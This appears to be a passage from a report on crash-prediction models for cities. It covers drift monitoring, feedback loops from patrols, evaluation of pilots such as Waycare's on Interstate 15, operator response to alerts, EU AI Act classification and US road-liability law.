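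Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Dynamic Crash Prediction Methodologies to FDOT Safety and Transportation System*, tested one commercial model before and after the pandemic began. The company Waycare trained it on 2015–2019 data from two Florida roads, a stretch of Interstate 95 and East Sunrise Boulevard. The model predicts whether a crash will happen on a stretch of road in the next three hours. The table shows how many of the periods with a crash it predicted:

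| Road and time of day | January–February 2020 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| I-95, 3 to 6 p.m. | 16 of 25 (64%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| I-95, all times tested | 16 of 45 (36%) | 12 of 67 (18%) |
| East Sunrise Boulevard, all times tested | 3 of 49 (6%) | 6 of 32 (19%) |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have reduced afternoon recall on I-95. But the drop amounts to two crashes, so it could easily be chance, and recall on the other road rose.

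Overall recall for I-95 halved, but most of that drop was unrelated to the pandemic. The model found no crashes outside the afternoon in any of these months, and the afternoon accounted for 56 percent of the crash periods tested in winter but only 33 percent in July. The mix changed partly because the software finished only 42 percent of the I-95 forecasts that the researchers requested. An agency that monitored only overall recall would have concluded that the model had failed in July. It should instead have investigated why the software did not finish more than half the forecasts.

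### What to monitor

A monitoring plan should state what staff check, how often, and what result makes them act. The example city's plan might look like this:

| Check | How often | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or impossible data | Every forecast | Any failure in a main data feed | Switch to the fallback at once |
| Traffic levels and number of flags in each district | Weekly | A large change with no known cause | An analyst investigates |
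| Recorded crashes against expected crashes, by district and time of day | Monthly | More than 20% apart for two months running | Find the cause, then recalibrate or retrain |
| Share of severe crashes in the places ranked riskiest | Quarterly | Below the level that the safety case requires | Withdraw the forecast until a new version passes |
| Police records against ambulance records | Yearly | Police miss more of one group than before | Correct the training data |
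| New roads, sensors or reporting forms | Before each change | Any change to something the model uses | Test the model on the new data first |

The limits are illustrative, and each one must allow for chance. If the city checked five districts every week and investigated every result outside the normal 95 percent range, chance alone would cause about 13 investigations a year. Requiring two such results in a row would cut that to fewer than one a year.

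Crash reports arrive late, so the most recent month always looks safer than it was. Suppose the model forecast 1,800 crashes for a month and the city has 1,350 reports at the end of it. If only 70 percent of reports normally arrive by then, the city should have 1,260, so crashes are running about 7 percent above the forecast, even though the raw count makes the forecast look a third too high. The analyst should score the forecast again when nearly all the reports are in. Ambulance calls can give an earlier warning, because the service logs them the same day.

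Late crash reports also make very frequent retraining risky. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *CV Safety Alert and Predictive Crash Location Integration* (2026) describes a live model for central Ohio that the state plans to retrain every day. A model like this will learn a false recent drop in crashes unless its training data leave out the latest weeks, for which reports are still incomplete.

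Ohio does have a useful monitoring dashboard that compares each reported crash with the model's risk score at the time. In June and July 2025, about a third of 70 severe crashes happened on segments that the model rated high-risk. Allowing for chance, the true share could be from 23 to 45 percent. In an earlier test on December 2022 data, about 20 percent of all crashes happened on high-risk segments, which made up about 4 percent of segments in any given hour.

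This does not show that the model improved. The later figure covers only severe crashes, and the department doesn't say what share of segments the model rated high-risk that summer. Finding a third of those crashes on high-risk segments would be an excellent result if the share was still 4 percent, but no better than chance if it was a third.

When a model gets the total wrong but still ranks places correctly, recalibration is usually enough. Highway agencies have long recalibrated safety performance functions, and Lyon, Persaud and Gross (2016) wrote a federal guide to doing so. The National Academies' *Calibration and Development of State-DOT-Specific Safety Performance Functions* (2024) covers state practice. In the simplest version, an agency divides recorded crashes by predicted crashes and multiplies future predictions by the result. If its rural roads had 600 crashes and the function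 predicted 500, the factor is 1.2. A single factor cannot correct the predictions if crashes have risen at night and fallen by day, so the agency then has to retrain the model.

Staff should find the cause of the drift before they recalibrate. A calibration factor calculated during a lockdown will be wrong when the lockdown ends, and one calculated while patrols are preventing crashes will be too low when they leave.

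### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Suppose the example city's patrols visit all 330 segment-and-hour pairs that the model flags each day, and they prevent one in five of the 30 crashes that would have happened there. Police then record 24 crashes there. The model's measured precision falls from 9.1 to 7.3 percent and its recall from 50 to 44 percent, although its predictions are as good as before. If the patrols prevented all 30 crashes, every flag would be counted as a false alarm.

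Ohio could run into this problem. The department will judge the model mainly by how often crashes happen on high-, medium- and low-risk roads. It also plans to use the scores to decide where to lower speed limits and position its safety patrols. If those actions work, fewer crashes will happen on the high-risk roads, and the model will appear to be getting worse.

Retraining makes the problem worse, because the new model predicts low risk in the patrolled places. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) compare this to flu vaccination in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Vaccination lowers the number of flu cases, and someone assessing risk from the new numbers could conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

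Take a road segment that would have 10 crashes a year without patrols, and a city that retrains its model each year on the previous year's crashes. Under one policy, the city patrols the segment only if the model predicts at least eight crashes, and the patrols prevent 40 percent of them. Under another, it patrols in proportion to the prediction, preventing 4 percent of crashes for each crash predicted. Ignoring chance, this happens:

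| Year | Predicted (all-or-nothing patrols) | Recorded | Predicted (proportional patrols) | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

With all-or-nothing patrols, the prediction is wrong every year and the segment loses its patrols every second year. With proportional patrols, the prediction settles at about 7.1 crashes, which is accurate while the patrols are in place but understates the risk without them by 29 percent. A city that mistook this figure for the risk without patrols might move them elsewhere.

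Liley and colleagues proved that repeated retraining can lead to either outcome. Predictions keep swinging if a small rise in the prediction causes an equal or larger fall in the risk. They also showed that a better fitting method can make the model perform worse in use. Training on several years of crashes at once would dampen the swings in this example but would not remove the bias.

### When patrols change what police record

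Feedback can also make a place look more dangerous than it is. Suppose two districts each have 100 crashes a year and police normally record half of them. By chance, they record 52 in district A and 48 in B, so the city sends its extra patrols to A. Officers there then come across more minor crashes and record 70 a year, compared with 50 in B.

After three years, the records show 210 crashes in A and 150 in B. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 times, so the model now rates A as more dangerous with high confidence. That rating is wrong, and the additional data has increased the model's confidence in it.

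Researchers have studied this loop mainly in predictive policing, where software forecasts crime and police patrol the places it flags. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) used a mathematical model to prove why such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on one such program, PredPol, which marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots. The arrests that followed became new training data.

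The feedback loop is probably weaker for crashes than for crime. Many offences enter the records only if an officer sees them, but injured people and witnesses report most serious crashes. Ensign and colleagues found that incidents reported by the public weaken the loop but cannot remove it. The loop has the smallest effect on records of deaths, at least where police hear about nearly all of them, and a larger effect on records of minor crashes.

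Traffic citations are the most exposed to this feedback, because officers write them where they patrol. The Tennessee Highway Patrol's map uses citations as an input, so it may partly predict where troopers have already patrolled. Nashville's police avoided one source of this bias when they planned high-visibility traffic enforcement. According to the National Institute of Justice, they used only crash data, not crime statistics.

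The two loops can also hide each other's effects. If the extra patrols prevent 20 of District A's 100 crashes and police record 70 percent of the remaining 80, they record 56. District A now has fewer crashes than District B but more on record, so the patrols seem to have failed.

### Estimating the risk without patrols

Liley and colleagues discuss three remedies: modelling the effect of the action, holding some cases out, and controlling how people act on the score. All three need a log of what staff did. Without one, an analyst can't tell a false alarm from a prevented crash. For each flag, the city should record the time, place, predicted risk and model version, and whether a patrol went. Ohio plans to log the time and place of each action and to compare treated with untreated sites.

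A log alone cannot establish whether patrols prevent crashes, because patrols usually go to the riskiest places, which would have more crashes than the others anyway. The city can measure the effect by leaving some flagged places unpatrolled, chosen at random. If it leaves out one in five, that is 1,980 segment-and-hour pairs in 30 days, with about 180 crashes at the model's usual precision. The 7,920 patrolled pairs would have about 576 crashes if patrols prevent 20 percent of them. Comparing the two crash rates would then give an estimated reduction of 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 32 percent. The unpatrolled pairs also provide training data on what happens without patrols. In retraining, each should count five times, so that together they represent all the flagged pairs.

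Holding places out can lead to more crashes. In this example, patrols could have prevented about 36 of those 180 crashes. Hold-outs do much less harm if the city has too few patrol cars to visit every flagged place, because some would go unvisited anyway and a lottery is a reasonable way to choose among places of similar risk. The city should not use hold-outs for minimum ambulance cover or for repairing a known hazard.

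An analyst can instead adjust the records. If patrols prevent 40 percent of crashes and police record six, the expected number without patrols is 6 / (1 − 0.4), or 10. If patrols prevent only 20 percent, the number is 7.5, so the adjustment depends on a good estimate of the patrols' effect. Analysts can correct for uneven recording in the same way, by dividing each district's recorded crashes by the share that police record. This gives 100 crashes for both districts (70 / 0.7 and 50 / 0.5). Ensign and colleagues take a similar approach to predictive policing, changing the system's inputs so that it can learn the true crime rate.

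### Testing whether predictions reduce harm

Even an accurate forecast can do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses this for medical decisions, and it could also happen after crashes. Suppose an ambulance service gives lower priority to crashes where a model predicts that the victims will die anyway. If the model is wrong about a remote road, help arrives late, more people die there, and the model looks accurate, so monitoring its accuracy would never reveal the mistake. According to the study, current guidelines for checking such models cover only how well they rank cases and are calibrated, not what happens to people when someone acts on the predictions.

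To measure benefit, a city has to estimate how many people would have been hurt without the forecast, so a before-and-after study needs comparison roads. If crashes fall from 400 to 320 on patrolled roads and from 400 to 360 on similar roads without extra patrols, the reduction due to the patrols is about 11 percent, not 20. Even with this many crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the patrols' effect runs from a 28 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase.

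The comparison roads should have had similar crash records beforehand, or the study should use empirical Bayes to allow for regression to the mean. Roads that lost patrol cars to the programme should not be used for comparison. Injuries in ambulance or hospital records are a better outcome measure than police-recorded crashes, because extra patrols can change what police record.

A city that already plans a staged release can turn it into a stepped trial. It might introduce the forecast in six districts, adding one every two months in random order. Each district provides a before-and-after comparison, and the districts still waiting show what happens without the forecast. The trial is easier to defend because every district gets the forecast within a year. Another change during that year, such as a new speed limit, could still confuse the result.

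Randomised patrol trials give stronger evidence, and police have run them for crime. *General deterrent effects of police patrol in crime "hot spots"* describes a year-long experiment in Minneapolis in which police gave extra patrols to 55 of 110 hotspots. Those places received about twice as much patrol presence as the others, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Observers spent 7,542 hours checking where the police were, which matters because a trial can fail if nobody carries out the plan. A city could use the same design for crashes.

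To show that the model is worth having, the city has to compare patrols sent using the model with the same number sent using a simple table of past crashes, rather than with no patrols. Suppose the model's flags cover 30 of the day's 60 crashes and the table's cover 25. If patrols prevent one in five of the crashes covered, they would prevent six a day with the model and five with the table, leaving 54 and 55 crashes citywide. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small difference, the city would need about 860 days under each method, or nearly five years in total.

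Testing the model's predictions and the patrols separately would be quicker. A silent run can show within months whether the model's flags cover more crashes than the table's, and a trial with hold-outs can show what share of crashes patrols prevent. The model's added benefit is the number of extra crashes its flags cover times that share, provided that patrols work about equally well in the places each method picks.

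### The Las Vegas pilot and other patrol programmes

The best-known claim for predictive patrols comes from Waycare's 2018 test with Nevada's highway agencies on 5.4 miles of Interstate 15 in Las Vegas. When the predicted risk passed 83 percent, Waycare's system alerted operators. Police cars parked in the high-risk area with their lights flashing, and message signs displayed instructions to slow down. The AASHTO Journal's *Predictive Technology Helps Reduce Crashes on I-15 Corridor in Las Vegas* reports the regional transport agency's statement that primary crashes, those not caused by an earlier crash, fell 17 percent without additional resources.

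That claim rests on very few crashes. Wang and colleagues report 57 crashes on the road in the 92 days from May to July and 15 in 29 days of August and September. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 18 crashes in 29 days, so the 17 percent reduction amounts to three crashes. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 53 percent fall to a 47 percent rise. To detect a real 17 percent reduction four times out of five, the pilot would have needed about 500 crashes in the "before" period. At this road's crash rate, collecting that much data would take more than two years before the launch and as long again afterwards.

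The pilot also had no comparison road, so a change in traffic between early and late summer could explain the difference. The analysts counted only 29 of the 61 days in August and September, and it is unclear from the account which days they chose or why. If they counted only days with patrols, these may have differed from the average day in other ways. Wang and colleagues add that the results came from Waycare itself and that they found no independent evaluation.

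The pilot also provides no way to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the police cars. Waycare reported that, on a road with a 70 mph limit, 91 percent of drivers slowed to below 65 mph where police were parked with flashing lights. Police cars would probably slow drivers even if their locations had been chosen without the forecast.

Better evidence suggests that patrols do prevent crashes. In *Does police presence reduce car accidents?*, Weisburd used the recorded locations of Dallas patrol cars throughout 2009. Police often patrol dangerous places, which can make it look as if patrols cause crashes. To avoid this problem, Weisburd studied what happened when officers left their assigned areas to answer calls elsewhere. A 10 percent drop in police presence in an area led to 2.1 to 3.5 percent more crashes there.

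That finding also raises a doubt about the Las Vegas pilot. If it used no additional resources, the police cars on I-15 would otherwise have been elsewhere, and crashes may have risen there. The published figures cover only the 5.4 miles.

*Southern Nevada collaboration leverages predictive AI to reduce speeds, crashes* (Roads & Bridges, 2021) reports a year-long follow-up in which primary crashes fell 18 percent and the share of drivers speeding fell 43 percent. These results also come from Waycare. A year is a much better test than 29 days, but Waycare announced the results in June 2021, so the programme probably overlapped with the pandemic. A comparison with an earlier year could therefore overstate or understate the benefit.

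A programme in Shawnee, Kansas, has stronger support. Police there used records of past crimes and crashes to choose where to patrol. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews evaluations, crashes fell 24 percent over three years relative to a comparison area. This is decent evidence that well-placed patrols reduce crashes, but it doesn't support machine learning, because ordinary records of past crashes may have been enough to place the patrols.

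### How staff respond to alerts

A forecast can prevent crashes only if staff act on it, and trusting it too much can do harm. In the Florida test on I-95, 134 of 162 alarms were false. With nearly five false alarms for every correct one, operators would soon stop paying attention.

Operators might be right to ignore the alerts. The model raised almost all its alarms between 3 and 6 p.m., when 13 percent of the periods tested had a crash. After an alarm in those hours, the figure was 17.5 percent, so the alarms added little to what operators could predict from the time of day. The city should find out whether the alerts are worth following before it trains staff to take them seriously.

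Wang and colleagues suggest that police could spend less time at a stretch of road that triggered an alarm, or not go at all, if it has had no crash in the previous nine hours. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms more directly. Ohio's dashboard lets users do this, but Waycare's platform did not.

The same test shows the danger of taking the absence of an alarm to mean that a road is safe. In the morning, midday and night periods, the model raised two alarms, both false, and missed all 65 periods with crashes. Most periods without an alarm had no crash, but only because most periods have none. A map should therefore distinguish "low risk" from "no reliable forecast", and staff should know at which hours the model has failed its tests.

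Control room operators may also have too many screens to watch. The Ohio Department of Transportation found that operators had to monitor several systems with separate logins and compare them by eye. It plans to show crash alerts and risk scores in the traffic software they already use, and to let that software start some responses automatically. This should reduce operators' workload, but when a response starts automatically, no operator has the chance to notice first that the forecast makes no sense.

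Records of overrides show whether staff or the model is more often right. Suppose dispatchers accept 800 alerts and refuse 200. If crashes occur after 9 percent of the accepted alerts but only 3 percent of the refused ones, dispatchers are probably good at spotting weak alerts. The true difference may be larger, since patrols prevented some crashes in the places they visited. If the two rates are the same, the refusals are not improving on the model, and managers should look at the reasons dispatchers gave for refusing alerts.

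For every severe crash in a place that the model rated low-risk, the city should also record the predicted risk, any missing data, where the nearest crew was, how long help took and what happened to the people hurt. It should do the same when staff rejected the model's warning. Hospital records can add injuries that were worse than they looked at the roadside. After a crash, it is easy to find a sign of danger that somebody could have noticed, so reviewers should also examine a few similar places where no crash happened.

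## What the law requires of cities and suppliers

A city that uses crash forecasts faces very different laws in the European Union and the United States. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the suppliers and users of certain AI systems before anyone is hurt, whereas American law mostly applies afterwards, when an injured person sues over a dangerous road.

### Two entries in the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including AI systems meant to be safety components in the management and operation of road traffic (point 2) and those meant to dispatch emergency services or set priorities between calls (point 5(d)). Automatic braking comes under separate vehicle rules.

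A system's risk class depends on what the supplier intends it to do. The same crash-risk model could therefore be high-risk in an ambulance control room but not in a planning office.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the entries with examples. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, so the final version may differ. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

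The Act also covers only AI systems. Under the draft, a questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system, so a fixed table of past crashes by district and hour probably isn't one either. An ambulance service that relied on a bad table could still leave people waiting as long as one that relied on a bad AI system.

### A ranking of junctions

A ranking used to plan road works is probably not high-risk. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the road system and so prevent physical harm, which excludes tools that only inform or support. For example, the draft excludes software that predicts when infrastructure will need maintenance, because it is one precaution among several. A ranking like Calgary's, which staff review years before any construction, seems even further from direct protection.

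An amendment passed in July, after the draft came out, makes this slightly less certain. Under the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A city ranks junctions to prevent injuries, so a lawyer could argue that the ranking qualifies. The argument is probably weak, because legislators rewrote the definition to keep the high-risk class from becoming too broad, and a ranking does not operate traffic.

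### A live highway warning

A live warning system is more likely to be high-risk, especially if it acts automatically. A model that predicts a crash on a motorway and lowers the speed limit on electronic signs resembles the draft's example of a high-risk system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights. The draft excludes from the high-risk category a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change.

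A dashboard that shows crash risks to operators falls between those examples. Its purpose is to prevent injuries, but it doesn't trigger any response automatically. If a European agency adopted the automatic responses that Ohio plans, the system would probably be high-risk. The examples don't make the boundary very clear, because the draft also counts a tool that translates between control-centre staff and drivers as high-risk, even though it is less directly linked to physical harm than a crash warning is.

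The draft adds a condition that could exempt many cities from the high-risk rules. A road-traffic system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that the national government has designated as critical under a separate EU directive. If two neighbouring cities ran identical warning signs, only one might have to follow those rules, even though a missed danger would hurt drivers equally in both.

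The supplier may not know whether a city is designated, because a designated authority does not have to disclose its status. The European Commission suggests that the authority can instead require compliance in its contract. An undesignated city could include the same requirement.

### An ambulance-stationing forecast

Point 5(d) has no such condition, so an ambulance forecast can be high-risk in any city. Two of the draft's examples are close to stationing, but they are classified differently. One is software that predicts how a wildfire will spread and either dispatches crews or clearly recommends where to send staff, and it is high-risk even though people make the final decision.

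The other is software that interprets weather data to help commanders place firefighters before a likely fire or flood. The draft lists it under point 5(d) but exempts it because it only prepares for an assessment that people will make. A general disaster forecast with no link to dispatching falls outside point 5(d).

By that reasoning, a map of expected crashes by district would probably be exempt or outside the list. Software that recommends moving a particular crew to a particular depot would probably be high-risk. The Nashville planning program makes such recommendations, and the hypothetical city's software would too if it issued a plan for the four spare crews.

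Asking a dispatcher to approve each move would not change the system's class. Selling the forecast and the planning program as separate modules would not change it either, because the draft treats modules that jointly shape a decision as one system.

But a map can influence a dispatcher as much as a recommendation can. If one district is red and the rest are green, a busy dispatcher will probably send the spare crew to the red one. A supplier could remove the recommendation, keep the map and claim the exemption, while crews went to the same places as before. An authority could reject that claim because an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. It would need evidence of how dispatchers use the map.

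### Claiming the exemption

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that people will make.

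A crash forecast can realistically use only the last of these conditions. The draft says that scoring or ranking data is more than a narrow procedural task. A forecast also comes before the dispatcher's decision, so there is no completed work for it to improve or check. A system that profiles people cannot use any of the conditions. A forecast for places would not normally profile people, but one that scored individual drivers might.

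The supplier judges for itself whether the exemption applies. Before release, it must record the system's purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not involve profiling. The supplier must also register the system in an EU database. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties. National authorities can ask to see the assessment, order corrections, and fine a supplier that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

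A city should check the database before it buys an exempt system, and it should be careful about changing how it uses one. Under the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk legally becomes its provider. A city that connects a general crash map to its dispatch software and uses it to direct crews may therefore take on the supplier's duties. The original supplier must then help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

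### Duties and the evidence for them

The Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between the supplier and the user. This table matches them to evidence that a city could hold:

| Duty | Who has it | What the Act requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Supplier | Identify foreseeable risks and test against limits set beforehand | A table of hazards, with pass marks dated before the tests |
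| Data quality | Mainly the supplier | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for gaps and bias | Police records compared with ambulance records, by district and type of road user |
| Accuracy | Supplier | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | Recall and calibration on the city's own recent data |
| Robustness | Supplier | Cope with errors and limit feedback loops | Tests with broken data feeds, and records of where crews and patrols went |
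| Logging | Both | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Every forecast, with the model version and what staff did |
| Human oversight | Both | Let trained staff overrule or stop the system | Exercises with planted errors, and records of refusals |
| Monitoring | Both | Watch the system in use, and suspend it if it may be dangerous | Monthly checks, and the name of the person who can switch it off |
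| Impact assessment | Public bodies and private providers of public services | Describe who could be harmed and what the user would do about it | Waiting times by district, and a complaints procedure |

A good safety case would already contain most of this evidence, but the Act does not require a particular recall or false-alarm rate. The supplier chooses the measure and the limit. It also checks its own compliance, because only biometric systems in Annex III may need an outside assessor. A supplier could state a low recall and still comply if it showed that the figure was appropriate for the intended use.

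Requiring limits before testing is still valuable, because a high-risk supplier would find it hard to defend loosening one afterwards, as SMIRK's developers did.

Six months of logs is too short a record to check a forecast of severe crashes. A city with 40 severe crashes a year would log only about 20 in that time, so it should keep its logs for several years.

The impact assessment covers effects on fundamental rights, and the user has to send the results to the national authority. Road-traffic systems under point 2 are exempt. A public ambulance service would therefore have to consider whether using its forecasts would make people in one district wait longer for an ambulance, but a road authority would not have to assess its warning signs in this way. The supplier of the signs would still have to check its data for bias. An ambulance service also has to tell its crews and their representatives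 before it introduces a high-risk system at work.

### Dates and systems already in use

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products. Suppliers and users must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, even for a junction ranking.

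Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a supplier follows the official standard for a requirement, authorities will presume that it meets that requirement. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its publisher has since updated.

The ROAD4SAFE project, which began in October 2026, is drafting ethical, legal and technical requirements. These could help cities write contracts, but following them would not give a supplier the same legal presumption.

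The high-risk rules will generally apply to systems released before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. If a supplier sells a stationing program to one ambulance service in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to others. But suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

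Until then, a supplier has a reason to release early and avoid changing the design, which is a poor incentive for crash forecasting because roads and traffic change. It is debatable whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change, but turning a map into a program that directs crews almost certainly would.

### Dangerous roads in American law

The United States has no general law equivalent to the AI Act, so a city there can use a crash forecast without first meeting comparable federal duties. The city's main legal risk is a lawsuit after a crash.

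State law determines when a government has to pay for injuries caused by a dangerous road. In California, an injured person generally has to show that the road was in a dangerous condition and that this caused the injury. They must also show either that a public employee's negligence created the danger or that the government had notice of it in time to act. Notice can mean that officials knew about the danger, or that it was so obvious and had lasted so long that they should have known. Many states also protect governments from liability for policy decisions, such as how to divide a limited road budget.

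A city that ignores warnings about a dangerous road can have to pay damages after a crash. In *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), New York's highest court upheld a verdict that the city was 40 percent to blame when a speeding driver hit a 12-year-old cyclist in Brooklyn. Residents had complained about speeding on the road, but the city had not adequately studied how to slow the traffic.

A high risk ranking is probably weak evidence by itself that a city had notice of a danger. A junction may rank high just because it is busy, and the ranking does not identify anything wrong with it. If an engineer then visits and reports that a hedge hides the crossing, the city knows about a specific danger. An injured person would have a much stronger case if the hedge was still there three years later.

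Often, though, the injured person cannot use the ranking in court. Section 407 of Title 23 of the US Code (formerly section 409) protects data and reports that agencies compile or collect to plan safety improvements under certain federal programmes, or to develop safety construction projects that could use federal highway money. In a damages suit over a crash at a place covered by these records, nobody can obtain them through the court or use them as evidence.

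The US Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), which followed a fatal crash at a junction in Washington State. The county had already asked for federal money to make the junction safer. The Court held that the law covers crash reports that a public works department collects for its funding application, even if police wrote them for another purpose. The law does not cover the same reports when they are held by a sheriff's office that collected them only for law enforcement.

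A ranking made for a federal road-safety programme would therefore probably be protected, but a forecast used to station ambulances probably would not, because its purpose is not to improve roads. If a city used one model for both, the city and the injured person would probably disagree about which records were protected. The law does not give the city immunity, because an injured person can still prove notice with other evidence, such as residents' complaints, if the city did not collect them for a safety programme.

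The argument for this protection is that agencies would otherwise avoid listing their dangerous junctions, for fear of creating evidence against themselves. But it may also keep a jury from seeing the best proof that a city knew about a danger and did nothing. Both concerns are reasonable, but refusing to look for dangers does not protect a city from lawsuits, because a court can find that the city should have known.

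The protection can also hurt the city, because the law has no exception for records that would help an agency defend itself. The city may be unable to use its own ranking to show that it repaired more dangerous junctions first, and might have to rely on records made for other purposes, such as council minutes about the road budget.
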